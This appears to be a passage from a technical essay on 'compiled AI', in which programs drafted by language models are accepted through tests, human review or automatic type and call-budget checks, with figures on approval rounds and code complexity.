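Compiled AI works this way, using tests for approval. Qi and colleagues suggest the same for repairs. When a function starts to fail its tests, a model samples a replacement, and a fixed rule in the program accepts it only if it passes all of them.

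Qiu and colleagues add human approval. A developer describes the procedure in ordinary language, a model drafts the program, and the two revise it together. A program is ready when it compiles, passes its built-in checks on a trial task, and a reviewer approves it. More than 90% of the 53 workflows were ready within five rounds of dialogue. In most of the remaining cases, the procedure itself contained contradictory business rules, which their owners had to reconcile before any program could follow them.

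The approval is only as good as the tests or the reviewer. In the insurance workflow, for example, the printed code omits a range check that the specification requires. Model-written code can also be hard to review. Trooskens and colleagues measured its cyclomatic complexity, which is the number of independent paths through a piece of code, and found an average of 23.8, compared with about 8 for code written by people. More paths mean more cases to test and more places where a reviewer can miss an error.

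The method also requires a recurring task. An insurer can spend days checking a workflow that will handle thousands of requests, but a person who asks one question about one long text will not review a new program first. For such questions, a model could assemble a plan from λ-RLM's combinators, and code could approve it automatically by checking the types, calculating the number of model calls and rejecting any plan over budget before it runs. This would allow new plans, such as one for pairs of users with different conditions, while keeping the limit on calls, but it would not show that the plan answers the question.
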